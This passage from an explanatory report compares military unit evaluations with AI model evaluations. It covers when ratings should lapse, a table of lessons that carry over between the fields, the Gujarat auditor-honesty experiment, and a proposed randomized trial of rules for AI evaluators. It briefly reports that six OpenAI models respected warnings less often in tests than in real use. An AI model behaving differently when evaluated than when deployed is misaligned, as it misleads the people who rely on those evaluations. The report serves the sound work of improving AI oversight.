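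An AI rating should therefore name the exact version it covers and lapse when the developer changes the model, its tools, its token limit or its safeguards. It also needs an expiry date, because attackers may find a better method without the auditor hearing about it. Between full evaluations, the auditor can rerun part of the test with the latest elicitation techniques, which costs much less than repeating a battalion exercise.

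### Which lessons have been tested in both fields

Some problems have turned up separately in military and AI evaluations, while others are only likely by analogy.

| Lesson | Military evidence | AI evidence | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague criteria cause inconsistent ratings | Units interpreted the same terms differently | Two markers judged similar answers differently | Yes, researchers have observed it in both fields |
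| Easy conditions inflate scores | Seven battalions did worse at the centers than their ratings indicated | Maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed automated tests | Usually, but not always |
| Raters with a stake in the result are too generous | Officers said that evaluators softened their reports | Developers have similar incentives | Probably, but the best experiment was on pollution auditors |
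| A certain number of tests is enough | It depends on how common failures are | It depends on how common failures are | No |
| A rating lasts for a certain time | People leave and skills fade | Versions and attackers' methods change | No |

The second row needs the words "not always" because all six OpenAI models in one comparison respected warnings less often in a test than in real use. An auditor who assumed that systems always behave better in tests would have adjusted those scores in the wrong direction.

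The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that its package of random assignment, central payment and backchecks made pollution auditors more honest. It supports using the package for AI evaluators only by analogy, because the same remedy may not work in both fields even if they share the same problem. A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second team can repeat it within days. A second team can also rerun an AI test, but the two teams may reasonably disagree about how much elicitation was enough.

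A regulator could test the new rules directly by randomly assigning some AI evaluations to them and having another team repeat a sample from both groups. There are far fewer leading AI developers than there were factories in Gujarat, so the regulator would have to randomize individual evaluations, such as one model's cyber test, rather than whole companies. If 29 percent of evaluations under the old rules were falsely favourable, and the new rules cut that to 6 percent, repeating about 40 evaluations in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The trial would need more evaluations if several came from the same company, because their errors would probably be related.
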